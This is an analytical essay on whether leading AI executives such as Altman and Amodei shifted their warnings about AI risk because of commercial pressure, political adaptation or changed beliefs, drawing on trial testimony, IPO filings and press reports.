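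A week after Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum before Anthropic's own share listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Amodei had proposed that all developers slow down together, so this does not contradict his proposal, but it does show how little he expected his company to slow down alone. Competition with OpenAI is unlikely to have inspired the proposal, since Anthropic had already called on June 4 for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.

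### What leaders and insiders have said about motives

Leaders may have changed their message because they became more confident about controlling AI, but Altman's confidence grew too early to explain the shift. In London in May 2023, according to techyes, he called the alignment of superintelligence "a technically solvable problem" and said he was more confident of this than he had been a few years before. He signed the extinction statement that same month, so his growing confidence evidently did not stop him from warning the public.

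Altman told Brian Schatz that experience had made him more afraid of excessive regulation. Mowshowitz guessed instead, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, that Altman was trying to "represent his business and fit in with the vibes". Mowshowitz is an outsider, but Altman's account is also hard to test, because the European delays he complained of hurt OpenAI's business too.

#### The trial between Musk and OpenAI

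Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, produced more direct evidence. In a May 2015 email included in Musk's court filings, Altman told Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Axios also reports that the two men founded OpenAI largely to reach AGI before Google and Hassabis. This is the same argument as the one about racing China, applied to a rival company. Altman sent the email three months after his blog post on the threat from superhuman AI, so he believed from the start both that AI was dangerous and that it mattered who built it first.

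Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In effect, he was saying that commercial pressure had changed the company but not its mission.

The leaders' personal financial stakes varied. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged that his share of the for-profit business might be worth $20 billion to $30 billion. Altman has said that he has no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run. He also owns a significant stake in Helion, a fusion company that has had dealings with OpenAI, and he chaired Helion's board until recently. He could therefore profit from demand for new power plants. The reporting on the trial does not show that this influenced his speeches about infrastructure.

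Testimony from former colleagues makes both Altman's warnings and his reassurances less reliable as evidence of what he believes. Former board members testified that they had removed him over his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said he did not always tell the truth.

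KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict did not settle whether Musk or Altman sincerely feared AI. The judge had stopped Musk's testimony about extinction because it was outside the scope of the case.

#### Former employees and private conversations

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote when he left in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told the Wall Street Journal that safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving, according to The State of AI. Both described commercial pressure on what their companies did, and neither thought his colleagues had stopped being afraid of AI.

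An anonymous employee of a leading AI company told Obsolete that they had discussed the subject privately "with basically everyone relevant" and that it was "usually" a genuine concern. The employee had reason to defend colleagues, but the comment is consistent with what the two departing researchers said.

When Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014, long before the shift, he wanted Musk to tone down his warnings about AI, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Obsolete cites. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. In 2016 he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. He seems to have discouraged the warnings because he feared regulation, but he may also have thought they were wrong.

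Amodei made the harshest charge of political adaptation. During the Pentagon dispute, he called Altman "mendacious" in a memo to staff and accused him of sucking up to Trump, according to *Caps out, knives out* (2026). Amodei later apologized. A rival's angry memo is poor evidence of Altman's motives, but it shows that Amodei considered flattering the president optional.

### Money and share listings

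Building frontier models takes more money than almost any private company has ever raised. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) said the cost was pushing even the strongest developers toward the stock market. The figures below come from ThePrint, from Mowshowitz on Anthropic's prospectus, and from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*.

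| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Large funding round in 2026 | $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion | $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion |
| Computing costs | About $50 billion expected in 2026 | About $800 billion of commitments |
| First filing for a share listing | June 2026, confidential | June 2026, confidential; public in October |

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Fortune (2025) noted that this would make it easier to raise money and could lead to a stock market listing. That same month, the company asked Washington for tax credits and warned of an "electron gap" with China. Commercial pressure would explain both the timing and the message.

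Money from the Persian Gulf put more strain on the leaders' stated principles. The Emirati investor MGX helped fund Stargate, which Altman had promoted as a project for American leadership. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states even though this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He still warned about authoritarian governments, so in his case the need for capital changed what the company did more than what he said.

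#### What the prospectus shows

A prospectus should be a good test of the commercial explanation, because a company selling shares has a strong reason to reassure buyers. Anthropic's prospectus was unusually alarming. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts its risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The company acknowledged that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

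Disclosure law weakens this test. The State of AI argues that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss until a prospectus turned such discussion into a legal statement. Anthropic's expectations about politics are more revealing. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (2026) reports that the company told investors its positions on AI safety might bring "political backlash". Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), quoting Axios, adds that the company had no plans to change its behavior.

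Anthropic's business plan is harder to reconcile with Amodei's warnings. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of that plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Six weeks before the prospectus, Amodei had questioned whether companies should pursue recursive self-improvement at all. Both statements can be sincere if he expects to be careful only when everyone else is. Investors cannot easily dictate that choice. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust can choose a majority of the directors.

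#### OpenAI's delayed listing

In September 2026 Altman called a stock market debut "ill-advised" and presented the delay as a way to protect decisions about safety (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). But the New York Times had reported on June 25, almost a month before OpenAI disclosed the agents' attack, that the company was leaning toward waiting until 2027 (Marcus, 2026). Marcus also repeated a rumor that advisers doubted OpenAI could get the valuation Altman wanted. By October, nervous markets had left Anthropic as the only technology company on the fall IPO calendar, according to KSL's *Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026).

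When OpenAI filed, it said some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", so Altman did not simply invent a reason in September. But the delay has many possible causes, so it is weak evidence of conviction.

### Were the warnings themselves marketing?

Some skeptics think that extinction warnings were a business strategy from the start, not a sincere fear that leaders later set aside under commercial pressure. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, which delayed regulation by asking for more research into a harm it already caused. He argues that AI executives instead drew attention to a future catastrophe so that discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information would look small. In his account, this also let them claim that only the people who built such dangerous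 systems knew how to control them.

His evidence is mostly about timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. However, the final act also put new duties on the makers of the most capable models, which would be surprising if the warnings had worked as a distraction.

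The usual reply is that the warnings came before the revenue. Altman published his blog post in February 2015, before OpenAI existed and years before it had anything to sell. Obsolete adds that if fear of extinction helped sell AI, the heads of the largest technology companies would have joined in. Most played down the risk instead. Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", and Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped".

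This reply refutes the claim that companies invented the fear to sell products, but it does not show that they never used the fear for commercial gain. Altman saw the commercial side early, joking in June 2015 that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it recruit staff, including Coxon. The established giants had less need for such a reputation, so their silence might also fit a marketing theory.

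The 2024 shift strengthens the skeptics' case. Companies risk little by warning of a danger before legislators try to regulate it, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047. But the marketing theory doesn't easily explain why, in 2026, Altman backed laws to slow AI and Amodei asked for government power to block training. In *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, Primack (2026) mentions a cynical explanation, that slowing development could cut Anthropic's spending on computing. Slower development could also cut the sales that more capable models would bring.

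Albergotti (2026) writes in *The real reason not to IPO* that a growing number of people in Silicon Valley and Washington call the 2026 warnings a coordinated "psyop", but he does not believe this claim. Coordination is especially implausible because the rival AI companies trust one another so little.

### Which explanation fits each leader

| Leader | Best explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
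| Altman, 2024–25 | Commercial pressure, reinforced by political adaptation after the election | Moderate |
| Altman, 2026 | Changed beliefs after the July incident, with a commercial reason to slow rivals | Low |
| Amodei | Both fears throughout; political adaptation in some official statements | High on the fears, moderate on the adaptation |
| Hassabis | Both fears, expressed within the limits of a large company | Low |
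| Musk | Little change to explain | Fairly high |
| Pichai | Different questions and settings | Moderate |
| Suleyman | Little change to explain | Low |
| Nadella and Zuckerberg | No shift, since they rarely if ever warned | High |

Commercial pressure best explains Altman's shift in 2024 and 2025 because it accounts for both the change he made before Trump's victory and what he stopped asking for. He kept calling for an international agency, which was a distant prospect, but dropped his call for domestic licensing, which a legislature might have imposed. He could still have sincerely concluded that regulators do more harm than good, since that belief would have led him to take much the same positions.

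Amodei is easier to judge. He told the Senate in 2023 that a pause would give power to adversaries, and he was still warning about both dangers in 2026, after the government had punished his company. His soft answer to David Sacks in October 2025 looks like political adaptation, but it did not last. He gave a reason for changing his mind about slowing down, and a recent incident supported it, though the critics are right that he has protected Anthropic's position among the leading AI companies.

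There is hardly any direct evidence in Hassabis's case. Obsolete suggests that he came under pressure from superiors after Google bought DeepMind, and Google's leaders have always sounded calmer than DeepMind's. Nobody has published internal messages that show him changing a statement because of that pressure.

Altman's 2026 position will become easier to interpret if OpenAI regains a clear lead. He would then give up far more by supporting binding limits than he did when his company was behind, so continued support would be good evidence that his beliefs had changed.
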